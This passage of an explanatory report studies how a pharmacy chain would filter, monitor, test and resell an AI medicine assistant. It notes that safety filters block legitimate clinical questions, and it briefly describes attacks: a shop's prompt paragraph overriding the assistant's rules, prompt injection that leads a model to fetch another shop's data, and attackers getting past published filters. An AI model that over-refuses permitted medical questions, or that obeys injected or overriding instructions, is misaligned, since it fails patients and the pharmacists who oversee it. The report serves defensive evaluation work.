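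The hosted services almost completely failed the medical test. Choi and colleagues built the test from requests that look harmless to a non-specialist, such as one asking how to give an intravenous feeding solution as an enema. Their categories of harm also include unqualified professional advice, whereas general moderation services look mainly for hate, violence and sexual content. The low scores therefore partly reflect that the services were built for a different purpose, but a pharmacy that relied on one would have the same problem. Choi and colleagues' own filter scored 91.2, a result that deserves some caution because they trained the filter on data from the same process that produced the test, and human experts checked only the financial labels.

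Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor in both general columns, so the chain shouldn't assume that the newest version is the best. The filters did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Even support for a language may not be enough. *TWGuard* (2026) points out that most tests treat each language as uniform, although usage and sensitive topics differ from place to place. The chain should test its filter on its own customers' messages, in every language they write in.

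A filter can also miss many harmful items or flag many harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items in Hu's tests. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a rival filter, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a set of harmless items. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5% of a thousand harmless prompts chosen to look toxic.

Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of pairs in which a harmless question received a harmful answer, often judging both safe. For a pharmacy, this is the most worrying result. If a parent asks an ordinary question and the assistant gives the adult dose for a child, a general filter will find nothing hateful or violent in either text. A plain rule that checks every dose in the reply against the leaflet and the child's age is much more likely to catch the mistake.

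Filters differ widely in speed. *RealGuard* (2026) measured 29 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 3. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured two filters that also handle images. The one that writes out its reasoning took about 10 seconds, and the one that gives only a label took 68 milliseconds. If the pharmacy checked a million messages and a million replies a month at 29 milliseconds each, it would use about 16 hours of one chip's time. At 10 seconds each, it would need eight chips running day and night, unless each chip processed several checks together. Customers would also wait about 20 seconds longer for every reply.

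### What comes with a hosted model

Companies that host models usually run their own filters. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant text, which a slower reasoning model then checks to help determine the response. These filters are among the safeguards for systems such as GPT-5. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation. Microsoft applies a default filter to the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. These filters all enforce the supplier's policy, which doesn't cover a wrong dose of blood pressure tablets. OpenAI's Moderation API is a separate service, and the application developer has to send text to it and decide what to do with the result.

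None of this protection comes with downloaded weights. Meta and OpenAI publish filters that anyone can use, but these are separate models that someone has to install and run. Meta's sample software for Llama 3.1 includes a default safety set-up, but a company that loads only the weights doesn't get it. The pharmacy's assistant will have no filter unless an engineer at the chain adds one.

### When nearly every alarm is false

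Suppose that 1,000 of the assistant's one million monthly messages are harmful, and the chain installs a filter that catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all these figures are invented). The filter catches 950 harmful messages and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

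hs / [hs + (1 − h)f],

where h is the share of messages that are harmful, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. When h is small, f matters far more than s. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would bring the share of correct alarms only to 9.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring it to 49%.

This problem may not show up in test results, because researchers often use about as many harmful items as harmless ones. On such a test, 99% of the pharmacy filter's alarms would be correct.

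The choice of filter therefore depends on how rare harm is and how much a miss costs. Hu compares filters by

R = (1 − h)f + hλm,

where m is the share of harmful messages that the filter misses and λ is the cost of one miss, measured in false alarms. Suppose a rival filter catches only 80% of harmful messages but flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. It would miss 200 harmful messages a month instead of 50, and raise 999 false alarms instead of 9,990. The first filter prevents 150 more misses at the price of 8,991 more false alarms, about 60 for each. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true of a message about suicide and false of a rude one, so the chain should set the threshold for each category separately.

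### Adding a second filter

If one filter misses 50 harmful messages, a second that catches 80% of harmful messages should catch 40 of them and leave 10. This assumes that the filters' errors are independent, meaning that harmful messages the first filter misses are no more likely than others to get past the second. If both filters fail on the same messages, the second may catch none of the 50.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two filters miss the same action, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. One of the models and a set of written rules missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

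The effect on the pharmacy could be large. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful messages, and their misses have correlation φ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The median correlation between two of Yang's language models was 0.43 when a referral to a human didn't count as a catch. At that correlation, with p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, the second filter leaves about 47 misses instead of 10. The median correlation between rules and a model was 0.014, which would leave 11. Yang's correlations come from agents' actions, so they may not hold for customer chats, but they are a good reason to pair a language model with ordinary rules, such as the check on doses.

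A filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combined system. When Yang added more rules to the rule set, it missed 20% fewer actions on its own, but the combined system caught nothing new because the language models already caught those cases. The chain should therefore measure how many harmful messages get past all its filters together. These tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the filters, and determined attackers get past published filters.

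If either filter can raise an alarm, adding a second one that also flags 1% of harmless messages nearly doubles monthly false alarms, to about 19,900. The chain can avoid this by copying OpenAI's arrangement, in which a slow model examines only what a fast one has flagged. Checking the 10,940 flagged messages at 10 seconds each would take about 30 hours of computing a month. If the slow model confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, 1,854 messages would remain, nearly half of them harmful. But it would dismiss 95 harmful messages that the first filter had caught, so alarms about emergencies and suicide risk should go straight from the first filter to a person.

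### What human reviewers can handle

At two minutes each, 10,940 alarms would take pharmacists 365 hours a month, the work of more than two full-time staff. The 1,854 that remain after the slower check would take 62 hours, which one person could manage alongside other duties.

The chain might instead send people only the messages on which the filter has low confidence. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, from 17.3% to 8.4% for the best of the five ranked models. OLMo-2-7B, which improved least, still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong. Tasawong and colleagues expected middling scores for sensitive texts that were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, but the filters often scored them near 0 or 1, so the messages that most need human judgement may never reach a reviewer.

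Human review can also become a formality. Reed and colleagues warn about people who approve an AI's suggestions automatically. That risk is especially high here because more than 91% of the original alarms are false, so a pharmacist who released every flagged message without reading it would be right more than nine times in ten. The risk grows when the queue is long, or when the screen shows the filter's result before the reviewer has formed an opinion.

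For the same reason, the chain can't judge reviewers by how often their decisions are right. It's better to add known cases to the queue without marking them. If managers insert 100 harmful messages over a month and the reviewers catch 85, the catch rate is 85%, give or take 7 points. Managers should also look at how long decisions take, because someone who clears a complicated medicine question in four seconds probably hasn't read it. They should also have a second pharmacist judge a sample without seeing the first decision.

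Reviewers would learn very little from checking unflagged messages at random, since only about one in 20,000 is harmful. They would learn more from complaints and from messages that scored just below the threshold.

Filter suppliers may also assume in their figures that human reviewers are on duty and check what is referred to them. One of the models in Yang's tests referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted referrals as catches or misses. A message sent for review at three in the morning is a miss if nobody at the pharmacy is on duty to check it.

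### Users in crisis and children

Blocking is the wrong response to a customer who says she has taken too many tablets or wants to die. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to avoid any conversation about self-harm, even if its reply would be kind and safe. That company still needs to point the user to help, and a pharmacy has much less excuse for avoiding the conversation. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to high-risk medical questions partly on whether they offer a safe alternative. General-purpose filters prevented some harmful answers but did poorly at offering safe alternatives.

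The chain should write its crisis reply in advance with clinicians rather than leave the wording to the model. The reply should be short, give the local emergency and crisis numbers, and connect the customer to the duty pharmacist, who should receive a copy of the conversation. The chat should stay open so that the customer can keep writing. A customer who has taken an overdose needs different instructions from one who has suicidal thoughts but has not, because an overdose may require treatment within hours. Some laws now require protocols of this kind, but a pharmacy would need one even where the law does not require it.

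A crisis reply can also appear in the wrong place, as it did in the plush toy the BBC tested, so staff should test the pharmacy's reply with ordinary questions as well as alarming ones. They should also test it at night and at weekends, when the transfer to a pharmacist is most likely to fail.

Age checks belong in the product's ordinary software too. The pharmacy holds a date of birth for every customer with a prescription, so the server can use it to stop a 14-year-old from ordering a medicine for adults. Asking the model to guess a customer's age from her writing would be much less reliable. For visitors without an account, the app can ask for a date of birth, but a child can type a false one or use a parent's phone. So the chain should make general answers safe for a teenager to read, and require stronger proof of age only for orders.

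### The cost to legitimate medical questions

The best objection to filters in a pharmacy is that they will block people who need help. Filters have already blocked clinical notes in hospitals. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 on Azure to summarise patients' notes at a group of London hospitals. Azure's default filter classified some of the language as violent and blocked the prompts until the team installed a custom configuration. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Azure's filter blocked 3 of 200 emergency-department notes.

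Safe medical questions often contain alarming words. *CLINIC* (2025) tests models with safe questions about killing bacteria, opioids in palliative care and the clinical definition of a lethal dose of morphine. A person caring for a dying relative might ask any of these, and a refusal could leave them without information about pain relief or send them to a worse source.

The objection is strong against default settings and against blocking as the standard action, but weaker against a filter that redirects. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a trial of a mental-health chatbot whose software steered users who wandered off the subject back to the conversation instead of shutting them out. If the pharmacy sends a doubtful question to a pharmacist, a false alarm makes the customer wait and takes two minutes of staff time. This works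 only while there are few enough false alarms for the pharmacists to read.

The chain can measure the problem with the 500 legitimate medicine questions it used to check fine-tuning. Suppose the filter flags 40 of them (again an invented figure). The fine-tuned model refused only 15, so the filter would be the larger obstacle for customers. The chief pharmacist reads the 40 and finds that 28 mention a maximum dose. The chain can raise the threshold for that category or add examples of acceptable questions to the written policy. It can then rerun both the legitimate questions and the 500 harmful prompts to see what the change let through.

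## Testing the finished application before release

Published safety scores usually describe a model on its own, but customers use an application that adds a company's documents, tools and filters. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, warns that a model with strong leaderboard scores may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and retrieval. Fine-tuning and retrieval can each weaken a model's safety, and filters catch only some of the harmful answers. Nobody can work out the combined effect by testing each part separately, so the company has to test the assembled product.

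The pharmacy chain tests one exact combination of model file, system prompt, leaflets, refill tool and filter settings. The test team sends questions through the same API as the customer app, and the setup differs from the live service only in that refill orders go to a dummy shop. The team lists the harms that matter, collects test cases, runs them, grades the answers, fixes what failed and reruns all the tests. It then records the decision to release the product or hold it back.

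### Choosing which harms to test

Goh and colleagues, from Singapore's GovTech agency, start from published lists of AI risks and ask how each risk could arise in the product. They advise focusing on concrete, present-day harms and having legal, product, technical and compliance staff review the list. Their list for government chatbots has three categories. The last column of the table gives invented examples of what the pharmacy might do with each category.

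| Category | What it covers | Harm that GovTech wanted to prevent | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm, other misconduct | Psychological harm to users, damage to the agency's reputation | Keep, with most of the effort on self-harm |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical questions | Physical or financial harm from unqualified advice that seems official | Test whether the medical advice is right |
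| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | Loss of trust in a neutral public service | Run a handful of tests |

GovTech gives "Can I take Panadol and antihistamine together?" as an example of a risky medical prompt. A government chatbot may do best to decline, but customers ask pharmacies this kind of question every day. Where safety is hard to judge, Goh and colleagues suggest counting a refusal as a safe answer. The pharmacy chain can't do that for most medicine questions, so someone has to decide whether each answer is correct.

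The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. IMDA suggests ranking these risks by severity and likelihood. The pharmacy would put inaccuracy first, since a wrong dose is plausible and dangerous.

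### Trying the tests on real products

GovTech tried its method on two public-facing chatbots before they launched. The team assembled 1,600 basic prompts, then applied attack templates to them to make 33,600 harder ones. It treated each chatbot as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. A language model was the most effective way to detect refusals because it could grade both chatbots, even though they responded quite differently.

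Goh and colleagues report that the tests exposed emerging risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release. The people responsible for the chatbots also became more confident in them. But the paper contains no safety scores from before or after the fixes. The paper is good evidence that an organisation can run such tests on real products, but much weaker evidence about how much safer the products became.

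AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a larger trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport's chatbot and a bank's email writer. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Participants in 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Testers rarely used ready-made public tests, except for content safety in public-facing products. The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot doesn't show how well the products did.

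AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot: test the risks that matter in the particular use, expect to create test data, look inside the application, and use model graders with care. The testing firm Softserve looked inside Changi General Hospital's application, which extracts facts from patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. The original test compared the final output with an expert's version. Softserve added a check of the extracted facts and another that ran those facts through the official guideline's decision tree in ordinary code. If a recommendation is wrong, these checks help testers tell whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

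The pharmacy could likewise record which leaflet passages the search retrieved for each test question. If the assistant retrieved the wrong leaflet but still answered correctly, it was right by luck and may get the next customer's question wrong.

### Checking the grader against people

At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to grade 30,000 answers. Companies therefore often use a second language model to grade them, with written criteria and sometimes a reference answer. IMDA warns that such graders can give different verdicts on different runs and may score longer answers higher. It recommends simple rules in code where the criterion is objective, such as whether a number matches. In AI Verify Foundation's example of poorly chosen criteria, a grader gives every fact in a summary equal weight, even though a colonoscopy report that omits the number of polyps may be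 worthless. In the pilot report, the accounting firm PwC raised the concern that a grader from the same model family as the application may also be biased, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

Goh and colleagues advise companies to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human judgements. In the pharmacy, two pharmacists would grade the same sample separately, without seeing the model's verdicts, and then resolve any disagreements. If they often disagree, the criteria are probably unclear and the model can't be expected to apply them well either.

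Suppose the pharmacists judge 40 of 500 answers harmful, and the model flags 32 of those 40 and 9 of the other 460 (invented figures). The model agrees with the pharmacists on 96.6% of the answers, yet it misses a fifth of the harmful ones. The chain should therefore report the share of harmful answers caught, s, separately from the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged, f. It can then correct the result of a larger test:

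true failure rate = (q − f) / (s − f),

where q is the share of all answers that the grader flags. Here s is 0.80 and f is about 0.02. If the grader flags 4% of 5,000 new answers, the corrected failure rate is about 2.6%. The estimate is still rough, because with only 40 harmful answers in the sample, the grader's real catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

### What a clean test proves

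Suppose the team runs 300 representative questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a month across the assistant's million messages. In general, n trials without a failure limit the rate to about 3/n at the same confidence level.

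| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Messages per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirements as 299 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, which is enough to find common faults, but the limits in the first two rows still apply. Its guide also repeats the pilot report's mistaken claim that 10,000 prompts can detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 trials would show no failure 37% of the time, and reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 trials.

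A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 trials rules out only failure rates above about 1.25%.

The same question can also get different answers, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 safety-related prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each. Every model failed at least once on more of the prompts with 100 repetitions than with three. This increase is partly expected from trying more often, but a product with many customers will also receive the same question many times.

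Broadwater's results depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Per 100,000 responses, gpt-oss-20b would produce 1,262 harmful ones and Google's Gemma 3N would produce 5,361. Including every failure to refuse and every garbled answer raised the totals to 7,821 and 19,504. These rates apply to the risky prompts in the test, so they don't predict failures in ordinary use. The 9,000 answers also came from only 90 prompts, so they provide little evidence about how the models would respond to other prompts.

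### Why hand-written questions are a poor sample

The 3/n rule applies only if the team draws its questions at random from the messages the product will receive. Staff tend to write clear test questions about problems they have already thought of, while customers misspell medicine names, ask three things at once and forget to mention that the patient is a child.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, prompts in the sets scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real messages. If an application passes every prompt in such a set, that doesn't limit how often it could fail in real traffic, because the failures may come from questions unlike any in the set. The comparison is less relevant to deliberate attacks, which these sets are supposed to resemble.

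Rewording questions adds less information than the total suggests. If the chain writes 30 questions and rephrases each in ten ways, the answers within each group will tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction,

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree. With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the test is worth about 158 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. The formula is approximate, but related questions always prove less than the same number of unrelated ones.

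A random sample of past chats that the chain kept out of training would be more representative, though those customers knew they were writing to a person. It would also contain few dangerous messages. If they make up one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of containing none. The chain therefore needs random messages to estimate the overall failure rate and selected ones to test rare dangers.

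Choosing test questions selectively can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the assistant passes 300 trials that resemble the 1,000 harmful messages it receives each month, the chain can put an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate for those messages, or ten failures a month. With random messages, it would need about 300,000 trials to establish the same monthly limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates a similar idea by learning which inputs are likely to cause failures and sampling more of them. The researchers tested it on templates for school maths questions, so its value for safety testing is unproven. *STELLAR* (2026) searches for failures in whole applications, including a BMW navigation assistant. Such a search finds faults for developers to fix, but the number of faults it finds does not show how often customers will encounter them.

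Many companies also hire a red team, people who try to make the product fail and adjust each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it includes. An unsuccessful campaign is stronger evidence that a product is acceptable when the method breaks unsafe products much more often than acceptable ones. If the method would break an unsafe product 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the product is unsafe by nine. If it would break an acceptable product 85% of the time, the odds fall by only a third.

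Kaur recommends testing the red team on a system already known to have the fault. The pharmacy has one because it kept the fine-tuned model it rejected for answering too many harmful requests. If the red team can't break an assistant running that model, its failure to break the new one is very weak evidence that the new one is safe.

### Effects that pass from one component to the next

Testing the whole product can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testers should also trace how each component's output affects later components. They call these effects a cascade.

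Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they are overwhelmed. The application retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. That result triggers a crisis plan, the model writes a reply to match, and the company files a formal report about what may have been ordinary stress. As with the halved dosage table, each component could have passed its own test.

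In an invented example, a similar failure in the pharmacy might begin with a privacy filter. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a six-year-old, and the filter removes the age as personal data. The search then returns the adult leaflet, and the model gives the adult dose. The output filter lets the answer through because the dose matches the retrieved leaflet. A test of the finished assistant would catch the error only if it included a question like this. Even then, the engineers would see only the wrong dose and might spend a week rewriting the system prompt instead of fixing the privacy filter.

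To find the cause, they need a record of what entered and left each component. They can then repeat the question with one component switched off, which IMDA also recommends. Testing every combination quickly increases the number of runs. Five components with two settings each have 32 combinations, so testing them all on 300 questions takes 9,600 runs. Six well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings in 1,800 runs, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when three components interact.

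Neumann and Singh base their argument on a survey of existing research and did not measure cascades experimentally. An and colleagues provide stronger evidence that components interact, because some models in their experiment became less safe even when the retrieved documents were harmless. Their experiment covered only a model and a document search, so it can't show how often longer cascades cause harm. Tracing is already justified for a product that gives medical advice, since the records also make ordinary faults easier to repair.

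### Does this let model developers off?

If every company tests its own application, the labs that train the models might do less testing. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could shift the burden in this way, but they say application tests should complement the model developer's rigorous safety evaluations, not replace them.

That is a statement of intent, and nothing in the framework would stop a lab from leaving more of the work to its customers. Still, neither side can do the other's tests, because neither has access to everything the other built. Good testing by the lab also saves the pharmacy work, because the results help identify likely risks. The time that application testing takes is a more serious problem for small companies. Many of the Singapore projects took 50 to 100 hours, which a pharmacy chain can spare but a single shop probably can't.

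### Deciding whether to release

IMDA tells companies to set their pass marks before testing, so that nobody lowers them to fit a disappointing result. Companies may change a mark afterwards if the evidence justifies it, but they should document the reason. For severe harms, such as dangerous answers about self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the known test cases. For other risks, a company can compare the product with human staff, the original model or a previous version of the product.

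GovTech's testing service, Litmus, requires 95% safe responses by default, which would allow 80 unsafe answers to its 1,600 prompts. IMDA defends this threshold as realistic because most users won't try sophisticated attacks, but it still expects developers to investigate even a single failure involving harmful specialised advice, which matters more for a pharmacy than meeting the threshold. Goh and colleagues add that an application with a poor score can sometimes still be released, since other measures, such as requiring users to log in, can reduce the risk.

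After each fix, the team should run a regression test, which repeats the whole fixed set of cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes to a system prompt can affect unrelated behaviour. The team also needs fresh questions, because it has been adjusting the product to pass the old ones. Even fresh questions can mislead a team that keeps trying until it passes. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a set of 300 questions will show no failures 22% of the time. If the team makes five fixes that don't change this rate and tests each on 300 new questions, it has a 72% chance of at least one result with no failures. Proving that a fix worked can take even more testing. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each version.

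Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes all its tests for severe harms and then answers 3,000 randomly chosen past questions without a serious error (again, invented figures). Pharmacists spend 100 hours grading every answer themselves. The failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 serious errors a month at full volume, and the chief pharmacist decides that is too many. The chain instead releases the assistant in a few shops that handle 10,000 messages a month, where the same rate would mean about ten serious errors.

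The release report lists the exact version of every component, the test questions, each failure and its fix, the pass marks and any changes to them, the remaining risks, and the names of the people who accepted those risks. Their approval covers only this combination of components, so the team has to test again when any component changes.

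## Offering the adapted model to other companies through an API

When the pharmacy chain sells its assistant to small pharmacies, it becomes a supplier. It sees messages from a shop's account, but it doesn't know who wrote them, what the shop's app displays around the reply, or whether a pharmacist reads the reply first. The shops may also want to write their own instructions for the model. Selling the assistant can bring new legal duties.

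A company that resells access to a rented model also has to answer for its customers' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that OpenAI classifies as high-risk gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model. A reseller with 200 customers could lose its service because of a few people using one customer's app. The pharmacy chain runs its own copy of the weights, so it has to monitor requests and block misuse itself.

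### Accounts, keys and limits

The chain should first find out who is buying. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that users register and log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Pharmacies are normally licensed, so the chain can check more thoroughly by looking up each shop in the official register. It can also ask what the assistant is for and whether children will use it, and record the name of a responsible pharmacist.

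Each shop then gets its own key, a secret code that its software sends with every request. If a key leaks, the chain can revoke it without affecting the other shops. These must be keys to the chain's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that model developers' terms prohibit reselling or redistributing the keys they issue.

The server also uses the key to choose which shop's documents to search and where to store the logs. The model should not make these choices, because a prompt injection could then make it fetch another shop's data. A reseller that rents its model can divide its account into projects. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains how to set up safety alerts for each project.

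Usage limits reduce the damage from a stolen key and slow down people who try many wordings to get past the safeguards. If a shop normally sends 170 messages a day (all figures for the chain and its shops are invented), the chain might allow 500 a day per shop and 40 per user, with a monthly spending cap. A customer who has taken an overdose could reach the limit, so the API should then return the emergency numbers and the shop's telephone number instead of just an error.

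The contract with each shop has to pass on the conditions of the original licence and usage policy. If the chain rented a model from Anthropic, for example, the contract would have to make the shop responsible for the required professional review of medical answers, because only the shop could carry it out. Partnership on AI warns that model developers may find their licences hard to enforce. The chain can enforce its terms more easily because it knows its customers and can switch off their API keys.

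Shops also need documentation that lists the questions and languages the chain tested, the barred topics, the known failures, what each filter result means, and whom to call at night. Without it, a shop's programmer might treat a withheld answer as a fault and resend the question.

### Identifying a user without knowing their name

To block one person without blocking everyone, the supplier must be able to tell users apart. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that applications send a safety identifier with each request, which is a code representing one end user. The application makes the code by hashing the user's email address or user name. A hash function always gives the same result for the same input and is very hard to reverse, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are.

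An ordinary hash of an email address gives limited privacy, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The small pharmacies should therefore hash addresses with a secret key that only they hold. The chain can add the shop's account number to each code, so that customer 1042 in one shop isn't confused with customer 1042 in another. The chain could then see that one user had asked forty times about sleeping tablets, but only the shop could find out who that was.

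If OpenAI is confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks the user's identifier. OpenAI's technical reference *Safety* describes records that give the identifier and show whether OpenAI has issued a warning or a deactivation. The reseller still has to stop the user from opening a new account. A mistaken block is hard to fix, since OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

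The system depends on honest and competent customers. A shop's software might create a new code for every message, which would make each message appear to come from a new user. The chain can catch this by comparing the number of codes with the number of messages.

### A small pharmacy rewrites the prompt

Suppose some shops want more than the fixed fields for their name and opening hours, so the API lets them add their own paragraph below the chain's instructions. One owner, tired of the assistant telling customers to phone, writes that the assistant is an experienced pharmacist, must always give a specific dose and must never refer anyone to staff. Fixed fields would not have prevented this, because the shop's software could add the same paragraph to every customer's message.

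The chain lets shops make the assistant stricter but not more permissive. The table shows how its safeguards hold up.

| Safeguard | What the shop can change | Effect of the new paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Nothing | Probably weaker, because the paragraph calls for direct answers |
| Barred topics in the chain's prompt | It can add topics | The model usually follows the chain's higher-ranked rule, but not always |
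| Filter for overdoses and suicide risk | It can add warning signs | Still works |
| Check of doses against the leaflets | Nothing | Still withholds a dose that is in none of the retrieved leaflets |
| Transfer to a pharmacist | Telephone number and hours | Fails if nobody at the shop answers |
| Refill tool | It can turn the tool off | The server still enforces the order limits |

The worst remaining danger is a dose that matches the leaflet but is wrong for the customer. For example, someone with kidney disease asks how much ibuprofen to take, the assistant gives the standard adult dose, and the dose check passes it. Before the change, the assistant would probably have sent this customer to a pharmacist.

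The chain could have caught the problem before any customer saw it. Its server receives the shop's paragraph, so the chain can hold each new version until the assistant has answered a fixed set of dose questions acceptably. If 200 shops each edit their text once a month and each edit is tested with 100 questions, the chain would have 20,000 answers to grade a month, and a model would grade most of them.

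If the chain skips this step, it may still detect a change through its filters. Suppose the dose check normally withholds 0.2% of a shop's replies, or about one every three days, and the new paragraph raises this to 4%, or nearly seven a day. An alert set at five withheld replies in a day would have about an 81% chance of going off on the first day and more than a 96% chance of going off within two days. If replies fail independently, the same alert would produce about two false alarms a year across all 200 shops. But the alert counts only the doses that the filter stops, so it can't show who received a dose that got through.

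The chain must act first because it controls the API. It should remove the shop's paragraph and leave the standard assistant running, since disabling the API key would also cut off customers who need the emergency reply. The chief pharmacist then searches the logs for dose advice and sends the shop the codes and times of those conversations. The shop's pharmacist must contact the customers, because only the shop can match the codes to names. If the owner restores the paragraph by adding it to customers' messages, the chain should suspend the shop.

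If the chain rented its model, the supplier might not notice any of this. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual identifiers for risky biological and chemical activity, so advice about ibuprofen is unlikely to trigger a block.

Some shops have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. A pharmacy that serves a hospice may need the assistant to discuss high doses of morphine with the hospice's nurses. The chain could offer a separate version to verified professionals, much as OpenAI has a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. That version would need its own tests and shouldn't be available through a setting in the public one.

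### Hidden substitution

The small pharmacies also have to trust the chain, because they can't see which model is answering. A supplier can save money by advertising one model and running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. If the chain compressed its model's weights from 16 bits each to 4, the 16-gigabyte file would shrink to about 4 gigabytes and could run on cheaper chips. The engineers might consider that change routine, but the release tests covered only the uncompressed version.

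Zhang and colleagues tested whether "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, serve different models from the ones they advertise. Some of these services operate in countries where the developers don't offer their models. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three services. They sent a set of questions to each of the 24 endpoints and used a program called LLMmap to compare the replies with those of known models. Eleven endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

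When the researchers tested the method on their own endpoints, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain eleven mismatches, but some of the individual matches look doubtful. An endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, though those swaps would normally cost the seller more. Two services' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than would be expected from such a swap, and that a match doesn't prove which model is running. The study also excluded documented channels such as Azure and OpenRouter, so it provides little evidence about authorised resellers.

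Its medical results matter most for a pharmacy. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but about 37% at all three services. Yet the model behind all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the services ran the right model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. Higher prices didn't predict better results. A buyer therefore has to test both the model's identity and the quality of its answers.

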